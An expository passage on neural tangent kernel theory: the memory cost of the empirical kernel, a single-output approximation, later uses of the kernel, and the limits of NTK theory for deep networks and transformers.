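A trained network's kernel can take too much memory to store, because with n training examples and C classes the kernel matrix is nC by nC. For all of CIFAR-10 that takes more than 1.8 terabytes. Mohamadi and colleagues instead use the kernel of a single output, the sum of the network's outputs divided by √C. Its matrix is n by n and takes about 18 gigabytes. They prove that at initialization the relative error for a pair of inputs shrinks like 1/√m as the width m grows. The theorem does not apply after training, where they rely on experiments.

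Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly uses the kernel this way, to measure networks outside the kernel regime. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) lists transfer learning and comparing architectures among the kernel's uses. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) treats natural quantities built from the kernel as candidates for the features inside a trained network. It states that its networks are not in the lazy regime and that applying the theory to them is speculative and should be judged by the results.

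Researchers still disagree about how well NTK theory applies to deep networks. St-Arnaud and colleagues challenge the view that the NTK cannot describe networks that are both very wide and very deep, but *Depth-induced NTK* (2025) reports that earlier attempts to apply the width-based kernel to deep networks either lost noticeable accuracy or needed unnatural initializations. It derives a different kernel by letting the depth grow.

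*Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) proves NTK-based bounds for transformers. It states that these bounds do not cover training in which the distance the weights move stays above a fixed size, or weight scalings that preserve feature learning at infinite width. According to the paper, covering those cases would require an equation for how the kernel changes during training, a description of the functions the final kernel can represent, and generalization bounds for regression with a kernel that changes over time.
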